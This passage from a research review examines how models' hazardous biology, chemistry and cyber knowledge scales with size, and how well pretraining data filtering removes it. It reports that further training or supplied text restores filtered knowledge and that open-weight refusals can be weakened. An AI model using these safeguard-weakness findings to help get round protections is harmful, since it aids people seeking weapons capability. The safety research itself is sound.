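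Using only the three Llama 3.1 models, which share a release, reduces these problems. From 8 to 405 billion parameters, their accuracy rises by 11.7 points in chemistry and 9.4 in cybersecurity for each tenfold increase in size, close to the 12.7 and 10.0 for the whole family. The mixture of releases therefore contributes little to the result in those subjects. In biology the increase drops from 10.7 points to 7.0. The mixture of releases could explain this drop, but we would also expect it because these larger models have little room left to improve on the biology test.

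Dombrowski and colleagues ran the largest model at reduced numerical precision so that it would fit on their hardware. If this lowered its accuracy, the true rise in accuracy with size is slightly steeper than the measured one.

Larger models may also be better at taking multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) treats shortcuts, ways of picking the right option without knowing the answer, as a problem for WMDP biology, and introduces a harder version in which the model cannot compare the options. If larger models are better at using these shortcuts, part of the rise in accuracy with size comes from test-taking skill. Comparing models within one family cannot separate this skill from knowledge, because both would grow with size.

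### Whether hazardous biology scales differently

If WMDP scores rose much faster with size than scores on ordinary subjects, larger models might be learning dangerous material in some distinctive way. A much slower rise might mean that developers were removing such material more carefully from their larger models. Comparing raw points would be misleading because the biology scores start higher and have less room to rise.

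A fairer measure is the percentage by which errors fall as models get larger. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answers 27% of WMDP biology questions wrongly and the 405-billion-parameter version 15%, so the larger model makes 44% fewer errors. Correcting for guessing would not change this percentage, because the correction divides both models' error rates by the same number. Shanghai AI Lab tested several of the same models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so we can compare its results with those of Dombrowski and colleagues.

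| Test | Errors removed, Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion | Errors removed, Qwen 2.5, 7 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 44% | 36% |
| WMDP chemistry | 43% | 28% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 30% | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% | 27% |

Accuracy on hazardous biology rises with model size much as it does on the two general tests. In Llama, the figure for hazardous biology falls between those for the general tests. In Qwen, it is slightly above both, but the difference is too small to mean much. This suggests that larger models know more about dangerous biology for the same reasons that they know more about other subjects.

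The comparison is imperfect because MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, GPQA Diamond mixes biology with physics and chemistry, and both demand more reasoning than WMDP. The scoring also differed, since Shanghai AI Lab used the standard settings of the OpenCompass evaluation package, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. A closer control would be ordinary biology exam questions, given to the same models and scored in the same way as WMDP.

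As a control, Dombrowski and colleagues included 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model grade the answers. Llama's quality score rose from 0.80 at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 8 billion and 0.97 at 405 billion. Scores on trivia of this kind level off sooner than scores on WMDP biology, as we would expect for facts that appear often in the training text.

### Newer families and exceptions

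Results by model size for hazardous biology come mainly from these two families. Dombrowski and colleagues say they would need to test more families before concluding that their wider finding, a growing gap between models with and without safeguards, holds generally. Evidence from newer models mostly covers related subjects or compares models by release date.

Larger Qwen 3 models also score higher on tests of ordinary knowledge. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), accuracy rose from 83.7% with 4 billion parameters to 87.5% with 8 billion on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions, and from 55.9% to 62.0% on GPQA Diamond. Shanghai AI Lab's results extend the range to 32 billion parameters and compare answering at once with reasoning at length first. On MMLU-Pro, the 32-billion model beat the 8-billion one by 13.9 points without reasoning but only 5.9 points with it, because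 the smaller model gained more from reasoning. The gap on GPQA Diamond did not shrink (8.6 points without reasoning and 10.6 with it).

Scoring a model by the probability it assigns to each answer letter gives it no chance to reason. The WMDP slopes may therefore overstate how far a small model lags behind a large one when both can reason, at least on questions where reasoning can make up for missing knowledge. Li's finding that reasoning adds little on obscure facts suggests that this effect is limited.

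Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models from four families directly on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge. They estimated each model's knowledge with item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. Knowledge rose within every family over 41 months of releases. This agrees with the Llama and Qwen results, but the models are ordered by release date. Newer models may be larger, trained on more text or better trained, so the trend doesn't show how much of the rise is due to size.

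Accuracy does not always rise with size. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a specialist biology model trained in two sizes, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with an otherwise identical recipe. This comparison is better controlled than those within Llama or Qwen, but it covers only a 2.4-fold change in size, and the tasks concern ordinary biology. The larger model was substantially better at recalling knowledge about proteins. On several tasks that involve interpreting a protein's sequence, such as predicting its fold type, the two sizes scored within a point of each other, and on a few the smaller model was slightly ahead. The developers suggest that extra parameters help most when a model has to compress a large and varied body of facts, which is consistent with the storage experiments.

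Scores can also fall because models refuse more questions. On Li's test of obscure facts, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, recalled about as much as a typical model with 18 billion. The older Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters recalled as much as typical models three and a half to four times their size. Li suspects that Scout's training made it decline questions when unsure, and his scoring gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. He offers a similar explanation for the Claude Opus series, where accuracy without extended reasoning fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 as refusals became more frequent. A replication that relied on written answers could therefore find falling scores from one model to the next even if the models' knowledge stayed the same or grew.

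How quickly accuracy rises with size in one family also does not predict how its models compare with other developers' models. *CyberCertBench* (2026), a test built from cybersecurity certification exams, shows a strong correlation between size and accuracy among open-weight models. But Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters and Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion scored nearly as high as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The trend within the Llama family would put a 14-billion-parameter model well below the 405-billion one.

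## Test accuracy across developers, years and weapon types

Comparing models from different developers can show whether the link between size and hazardous knowledge holds beyond the Llama and Qwen models. It can also include closed models, which include the strongest systems, although their developers rarely publish sizes. However, size, training compute, training text, reasoning training and release date tend to change together, and any of them could raise a score.

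A little algebra shows how this distorts the measured effect of size. Suppose accuracy depends on *n*, the logarithm of a model's size, and on *q*, the quality of its training:

accuracy = *a* + *bn* + *cq*

If *q* rises on average by *d* for each tenfold increase in size, a line fitted to size alone has a slope of *b* + *cd* instead of *b*. This slope is too steep if developers train their larger models better, and too shallow if the small models in the sample are newer than the large ones, which makes *d* negative.

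### The "Safetywashing" analysis of 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which AI safety tests measure something other than general ability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project behind WMDP, one of the tests they examined.

They first gave each model a single score for general capability. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, language and exam knowledge, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models as far apart as possible. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that test, then:

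capability scoreᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen 1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 1.10 and the older Falcon model with 40 billion scored 0.54, so even in 2024 a newer model could outscore one five times its size.

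Ren and colleagues then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. If *d* is now the gap between a model's two ranks and *n* the number of models, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings. The researchers also correlated scores on the safety tests with training compute, which they could look up or estimate for 21 of the models.

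| Part of WMDP | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, more correct answers therefore gave a lower score. A correlation of −87.5% means that more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge, and it would be +87.5% if WMDP were scored by accuracy. With 26 models, a correlation that strong implies that a model's rank on WMDP biology typically differed from its capability rank by about four places.

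The analysis cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, because Ren and colleagues estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Among base models, which have had no chat training, capability and compute were 96.5% correlated. The finding fits the earlier comparison of error rates within Llama and Qwen, where larger models improved on hazardous biology much as they did on general tests.

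Knowledge grew reliably with capability in these models, but resistance to misuse did not. On three tests of attacks designed to get past a model's refusals, the correlations with capability ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%, so more capable models resisted such attacks slightly less well, if they differed at all.

### Whether size ordered the models of 2025

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from seven developers on WMDP biology and chemistry. The February 2026 edition of its report covers newer models and updates five other kinds of risk, but leaves these scores unchanged. The lab also used BioLP-Bench, which has 800 laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. The model has to find the mistake that would make the procedure fail. The table shows the 13 open-weight models in order of total size.

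| Model | Parameters (billions) | Reasons at length | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | No | 73.5% | 53.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | No | 71.6% | 53.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 | Yes | 78.6% | 61.8% | 12.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 | No | 79.4% | 65.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | No | 80.7% | 59.8% | 8.0% |
| QwQ | 32 | Yes | 82.2% | 69.6% | 21.6% |
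| Qwen 3 | 32 | Yes | 83.4% | 67.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | No | 83.2% | 65.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | No | 81.6% | 64.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | No | 81.3% | 64.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | No | 85.1% | 69.4% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 685 (37 active) | No | 84.4% | 77.2% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 685 (37 active) | Yes | 86.3% | 78.9% | 20.9% |

Models with more total parameters generally scored higher on stored knowledge. The Spearman correlation between total size and accuracy is 0.87 for WMDP biology and 0.75 for WMDP chemistry. The two DeepSeek models beat every 70-billion-parameter model in both subjects, although they use only 37 billion parameters for each word. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that recall depends on total size.

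On BioLP-Bench the correlation is 0.22, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 13 models. Leaving out the reasoning models and switching off reasoning in the two Qwen 3 models raises it only to 0.30. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model found more errors than the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Tests of recall therefore support the claim that larger models are more dangerous much more strongly than this test of troubleshooting does, even though troubleshooting is closer to the help a person in a laboratory would want.

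A straight line fitted to the 13 biology scores rises by 5.2 points for each tenfold increase in model size, compared with 7.9 points for the three Llama 3.1 models alone. The algebra implies a shallower slope for the full set when the small models are newer, as Qwen 3 is here. In chemistry, the two slopes are almost the same, at 9.6 and 9.5.

### Small recent models against large older ones

Comparing models of the same size helps to separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. QwQ is a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built from Qwen 2.5 and trained to reason. It beat the ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size by 1.5 points in biology, 9.8 in chemistry and 13.6 on BioLP-Bench. Turning reasoning on in Qwen 3 raised its chemistry scores by about 7 points at both 8 and 32 billion parameters, but its biology scores by only 1.6 and 0.5 points respectively.

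Across developers, a gain of 7 to 10 points in chemistry corresponds to roughly a five- to tenfold increase in model size. That gain allowed QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, to match the 405-billion-parameter Llama in chemistry. WMDP chemistry probably has more questions that a model can work out from general principles, whereas the biology questions mostly depend on whether it has retained a fact.

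With reasoning switched off, Qwen 3 scored only slightly higher than Qwen 2.5. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% in biology and 60.3% in chemistry, gains of 2.2 and 0.5 points. The smaller model gained 3.5 points in biology, but it also had slightly more parameters than its predecessor. These small gains are close to Li's finding of almost no improvement over time in recall of obscure facts at a fixed size.

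In biology, a good 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 matched previous-generation models of about 70 billion parameters and scored only 2 or 3 points below the best very large models.

### Where WMDP is near its ceiling

That gap is small partly because WMDP biology left little room for higher scores. Seven models from five developers scored between 84.4% and 87.7%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 87.1%.

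When scores on a test are near their ceiling, they can understate how much models have improved. On WMDP biology, o4-mini scored only 2.2 points higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from five months earlier. But it scored 77.8% on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o, and 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, compared with 14.9%.

The other parts of WMDP reached high scores at different times. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that the top cybersecurity score rose from 68.9% to 88.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Top chemistry scores rose only slightly. The best chemistry score in the Shanghai tests was 79.4%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

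Shanghai AI Lab uses "saturation" differently, to mean that every model outscored the human experts. A test can be saturated in this sense and still separate models well. WMDP chemistry is one such test, with model scores spread over 26 points.

### What expert scores can tell us

The expert reference score for WMDP is 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Shanghai AI Lab takes both figures from Dev and colleagues, who gave the questions in each subject to two specialists. The specialists had up to a week but could not consult outside resources. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.47 and 0.24. Two people are too few to represent a profession. No specialist remembers details from every branch of a field, though a model trained on the field's whole literature might, and working scientists look such details up.

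Scoring above the biology experts on WMDP is weak evidence of practical ability. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters beat those experts by 11 points, but it found only 2.3% of the errors in BioLP-Bench, compared with 38.4% for human experts. Even a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored above the WMDP experts in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues.

Models began to pass experts later on more practical tests. In mid-2025 o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were ahead of the experts on BioLP-Bench, at 45.1% and 44.6%, while the best open-weight model scored 21.6%. No model in the Shanghai tests matched the experts on planning molecular cloning (the best scored 45.5% against 60%) or on questions about DNA and protein sequences (62.7% against 79%). By the third quarter Concordia AI counted two models above the experts on cloning, and the best sequence score had risen to 71.5%. Some of these comparisons put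 the models at a disadvantage, because Shanghai AI Lab ran them without tools on several tests whose designers expected the use of databases or software.

Shanghai AI Lab also uses expert scores to set a proposed "yellow line", the point at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. For hazardous biology, its safety score is the average of four numbers: the error rates on WMDP and on a test of predicting which proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The line is about 55%, the score of a model that matches the experts on WMDP and has an assumed 80% accuracy on the toxicity test and 80% refusal rate on each set of requests. A model crosses the line if it scores below that.

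Half of that safety score comes from refusals, which suits a model that only its developer can run. The score overstates the safety of an open-weight model, because users can weaken the refusals. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scores about 64% and passes easily because of its refusal rates of 100% and 74%. If it refused nothing, its score would be 20%.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, on the four SecureBio knowledge tests and on WMDP chemistry. For the SecureBio tests, it used each model's highest reasoning setting, allowed no tools and ran every test three times. SecureBio's expert references are more demanding than WMDP's. On MBCT and HPCT, each expert answered only questions in their own field, so the models were compared with specialists.

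| Test | Expert reference | Highest score | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
| VCT, virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% |
| HPCT, human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 61.0% |
| WCB, advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| WMDP chemistry | 43.3% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) | 62.4% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%, and on molecular biology, where the lowest score was 43.2%. This kind of knowledge is therefore no longer confined to closed systems.

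Exact-match scoring exaggerates the models' lead over experts. If each VCT question had seven statements, judged independently, the experts' score of 21.1% would correspond to judging 80% of statements correctly, and GLM-5.2's 56.4% to judging 92% correctly.

These results are a weak test of whether larger models still score higher. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Going by their names, Inkling 1T has about a trillion and GPT-OSS-120B about 120 billion. Inkling beat Beam by 3.3 points on molecular biology and 3.5 on virology, but Beam came first on human pathogens and Inkling finished outside the top five. No model, including GPT-OSS-120B, was more than 5.3 points behind Beam on molecular biology or 12.7 on human pathogens.

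Differences of this size are hard to interpret. The human-pathogen test has only 100 questions, so a score of 61% has a margin of error of almost 10 points. Running the test three times reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the error from having so few questions. The expected effect of model size is also small. On Li's line for obscure facts, doubling a model's size adds about 5 points, and cutting it to a quarter removes about 10.

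The models also ranked differently from test to test. Beam was first on human pathogens, joint third on virology and eighth on both molecular biology and advanced research problems. The rankings would agree much better if general capability alone determined scores. Ren and colleagues found their strong correlations in a group that included very weak models. General capability varies less among 13 strong models, so training text, training method and luck matter more. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation, even if the underlying relationship has not changed.

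### Chemical weapons

In Reflection AI's tests, models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP chemistry. Kimi K3 and the two GLM models scored between 77% and 78.2%, about the same as the best model in the 2025 Shanghai tests. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because Reflection AI took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, which gave it no chance to reason.

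Dombrowski and colleagues also read the letter probabilities, and under their version of the method the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 73%. Beam, which is newer and has more parameters in total, scored 62.4%. The difference is too large to be due to chance in which questions the test contains. Reflection AI probably did not remove weapons-related chemistry deliberately, since it describes filtering out duplicates, personal data and explicit content and leaves filters for specific harms to future models. Beam's focus on coding and reasoning may have left less room for chemistry, or a model trained to reason may do badly when it has to answer at once. Other recent models did well under the same scoring, however, so reasoning training cannot always have that effect.

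Training compute is another possible reason. Beam's main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated as six times its active parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The large Llama model uses 17 times as many parameters for each token, so it would have reached the same total after 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with the 23.8 trillion that Beam trained on. So although Beam has more total parameters than Llama, it almost certainly used less training compute.

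Chemical knowledge would matter less if models reliably refused to share it, but tests of this give conflicting results depending on which requests they use. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that safeguards are weaker in chemistry than in biology. On one set of openly harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters refused 59.6% of those in biology and 1.3% in chemistry, and DeepSeek V3 refused 54.9% and 3.3%. On SOSBench, a set of subtler requests based on official hazard classifications, most models refused more often in chemistry. DeepSeek V3 refused 12.8% in biology and 47.6% in chemistry.

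### Radiological and nuclear weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most of the safety frameworks published by leading developers cover radiological and nuclear threats as well as chemical and biological ones. The public tests discussed here do not cover radiological or nuclear threats. WMDP has no questions on either subject, and Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and Reflection AI report on biology, chemistry and computer attacks without a separate nuclear or radiological category. These results therefore do not show how knowledge of radiological or nuclear weapons changes with model size. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern for any subject the training text covers, but that is an inference from other subjects.

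Secrecy is probably one reason for the lack of public tests. Governments classify much of the important information about nuclear weapon design, so an independent scientist may be unable to write a good question, check its answer or publish it. Classification should also keep the most important details out of ordinary training text. A proxy test could use the open literature on reactor physics or radiation safety, but its writers could not easily check whether it tracks the secret material. For biology, Li and colleagues could at least compare their public questions with a private set.

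Test-makers may also think that knowledge matters less for these weapons. In a rough model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of having the knowledge (*K*), obtaining the materials (*M*) and carrying out the work (*S*).

chance of success = *K* × *M* × *S*

If a language model raises *K* by some amount, the chance of success rises by that amount times *M* × *S*. Knowledge therefore adds most where materials and skill are obtainable. A given gain in knowledge adds 500 times as much when *M* is one in two as when it is one in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, but they help to explain why weapon types differ.

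A nuclear explosive needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which states produce at great expense and guard closely. For anyone without access to either, *M* is close to zero and better answers from a language model change little. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so the material barrier to a radiological device is lower, but spreading contamination requires much less specialist knowledge, so a model can add less. A chemical weapon requires enough material for the area attacked, and many of the starting chemicals are controlled. A pathogen that spreads between people multiplies by itself, so a small quantity could do very great harm. Knowledge and laboratory skill are therefore a larger part of the barrier to a biological weapon, which is one reason most testing concentrates on biology.

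The three factors are not independent. As Li and colleagues argued, some knowledge helps a person get around physical constraints, so it raises *M* as well as *K*. This effect matters more for chemicals, which have many suppliers and legitimate uses, than for nuclear material.

How far written knowledge can replace skill is also disputed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could do difficult chemistry, but not how often such attempts fail, since failures attract less attention. It also involved an explosive rather than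 a chemical weapon. The case is less informative about biology, because growing a virus requires keeping living cells healthy, which can go wrong in ways that chemical synthesis does not.

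## Experiments that change the training data

Comparisons between existing models cannot show whether a large model has to hold hazardous knowledge, because developers give their larger models more computing power and sometimes different text. Researchers can test this more directly by training two models of the same size and design on the same amount of text, but leaving dangerous biology out of one model's training text. If the two then score differently, the missing text is the likely cause.

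Few experiments of this kind are public, because researchers have to train each model from scratch. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and non-profit groups lack the money and time for such work. Companies could afford it, she said, but they keep their training methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

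### Filtering dangerous biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes a detailed public experiment by Biderman's group and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mix of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions.

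Their data filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's makers had classed as close to hazardous knowledge. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were more typical of those papers than of general biology. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model that had learned from about 198,000 labelled documents selected which of the rest to remove. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

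The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final-phase documents. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

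The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology in three forms. The "harder" version drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the "options hidden" version, the researchers compared the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the alternatives. The last column covers the general exam questions of MMLU. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Harder version | Options hidden | MMLU |
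|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strong filter lowered accuracy on the full test by 12.9 points. Corrected for guessing, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.20, so the model lost slightly less than half of what it had appeared to know. With the options hidden, it did no better than chance. In the Llama 3 family, a tenfold increase in size added 10.7 points, so a loss of 12.9 points would correspond to a model about 16 times smaller.

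The strong filter also removed a lot of harmless text. On a labelled sample that included web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents close to hazardous knowledge, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Losing that much ordinary biology alone could have lowered the scores. The researchers trained another model with both stages of the filter running throughout, which kept more ordinary science. Its accuracy still fell to 35.3% on the harder version and 25.7% with the options hidden, so removing the specialised text probably caused most of the drop in accuracy.

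The filtered models might also have had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on about 99,000 such questions, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both gained about 2 points on the harder version, and the gap between them stayed close to 10 points.

Neither filter reduced general knowledge much. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. The effect on ordinary biology is less clear, because the researchers measured school and college biology separately but give the results only in a chart, and their claim of no overall loss applies to abilities outside biology.

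### Further training and information in the prompt

A filter protects an open-weight model only if further training cannot easily restore the missing knowledge. The researchers trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers close to hazardous biology. They report that the models resisted relearning the subject for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Extra training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not change the filtered models' scores. This durability also strengthens the causal evidence, because a model that still held the knowledge in suppressed form should have recovered it quickly.

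The researchers are cautious about how much protection this gives. The further training used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run it could run it for longer at little extra cost. They expect getting good training text to be the greater obstacle, since truly dangerous text should be harder to assemble than WMDP's proxy material, which was already costly. It is unknown how much such text an attacker would need.

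Filtering had little effect when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts from their parameters, but they could still read a technical passage and use it.

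A different safeguard, circuit breaking, did reduce the models' ability to use the abstracts. This extra training disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, and it worked alongside filtering. But no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood both further training and supplied information.

They also point out that a person who can find the right passage to give a model could read it themselves, which limits the uplift. This argument is weaker for someone who can find a paper but cannot understand it.

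### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering all CBRN weapons, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared six ways of detecting dangerous documents, then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, filtering the data for one model in each pair.

The researchers' chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They call this a 33% reduction because accuracy above random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology, general exam questions, code or prose. Mathematics results varied more across filter settings.

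Anthropic's filter lowered the score by 2.9 points, compared with 12.9 in *Deep Ignorance*, but Anthropic's unfiltered model had much less knowledge to lose. Measured by scores above guessing, Anthropic's filter removed about a third of the apparent knowledge, and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a little under half. Chen and colleagues could also have set their filter to remove more, at a greater risk to ordinary scientific knowledge. They describe the model's size only as "medium", so the result provides little evidence about how the effect changes with size.

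Their work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model on the filtered text. The best detector on artificial test documents was a large language model given written instructions. Running it on the whole training collection would have taken too much computation, so the researchers tried it as a second check after a detector that needed less. The model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filtering at all. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks the knowledge.

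### Whether filtering works better as models grow

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how filtering interacts with size. Models this small show too little knowledge of dangerous biology for a useful test, so the researchers used medicine as the stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the closely related subject they wanted the models to keep.

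Rathi and Radford's main innovation was to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. A harmless article may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. They used a small classifier to label each token as medical or not. In one version, they let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

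They measured the effect on medical text by comparing each filtered model with unfiltered ones. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount *C′*, filtering has slowed its learning by a factor of *C*/*C′*. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, this factor was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

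A simple version of their scaling curves shows why. Suppose the error in predicting medical text falls as *aC*^(−*p*) without filtering and as *bC*^(−*q*) with it. Setting the error of the filtered model equal to that of the smaller unfiltered one gives:

*C* / *C′* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(1 − *q*/*p*)

Filtered models improved at medicine more slowly with added compute than unfiltered models did, so *q* is smaller than *p* and the ratio grows with *C*. But *q* is still above zero, so a larger filtered model predicts medical text better than a smaller one. Filtering "works better" at larger sizes in the sense that the filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

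The factor of 7,000 in compute corresponds to a smaller factor in model size. Rathi and Radford increased parameters and training text roughly in step, so compute rose with about the square of the parameter count. A model trained with 7,000 times less compute would therefore have about 84 times fewer parameters, or some 21 million. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the exact factor appears to rely on extending the trend line. For document filtering, the equivalent model has about 330 million parameters.

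Only the largest models were good enough to test with questions. After filtering, they scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores did not drop noticeably in subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they added a few more errors, filtering became much less effective. Larger filtered models also needed less further training, relative to their original training compute, to regain medical knowledge.

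O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, has since predicted that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models become more capable. The trend so far points the other way, but it has only been measured up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model is 225 times bigger.

### Why halving the biology text made little difference

OpenAI's experience with its open-weight model gpt-oss seems to conflict with these results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous biology and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini did not have the same cut. Because the two models performed alike on general science and mathematics tests, the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology. But they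 also scored about the same on biology tests, even after extra training to keep refusals from distorting the comparison.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a matched experiment. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, and the model may differ from gpt-oss in many other ways. OpenAI reused a filter from the earlier GPT-4o for gpt-oss, so o4-mini's data may have been filtered the same way. In that case, the comparison tests only the effect of halving some biology text.

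Halving the amount of training text on a subject should have only a small effect. Suppose, as in the earlier account of recall, that the fact at rank *r* appears *A*/*r* times in the training text and that a model retains facts that appear at least *t* times, so that it retains facts up to rank *R* = *A*/*t*. Halving *A* then halves *R*, just as halving the model's size would. On the Llama line, this lowers the score by about 3 points (10.7 × log₁₀ 2), which is easy to miss on a test with a few hundred questions.

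Removing 98% of the text divides *A* by 50, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 18 points. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled sample, and accuracy fell by 12.9 points. Although the agreement is rough and the Llama models had much more training than the model in that experiment, it shows that removing nearly all of the text can have a large effect even if removing half has almost none.

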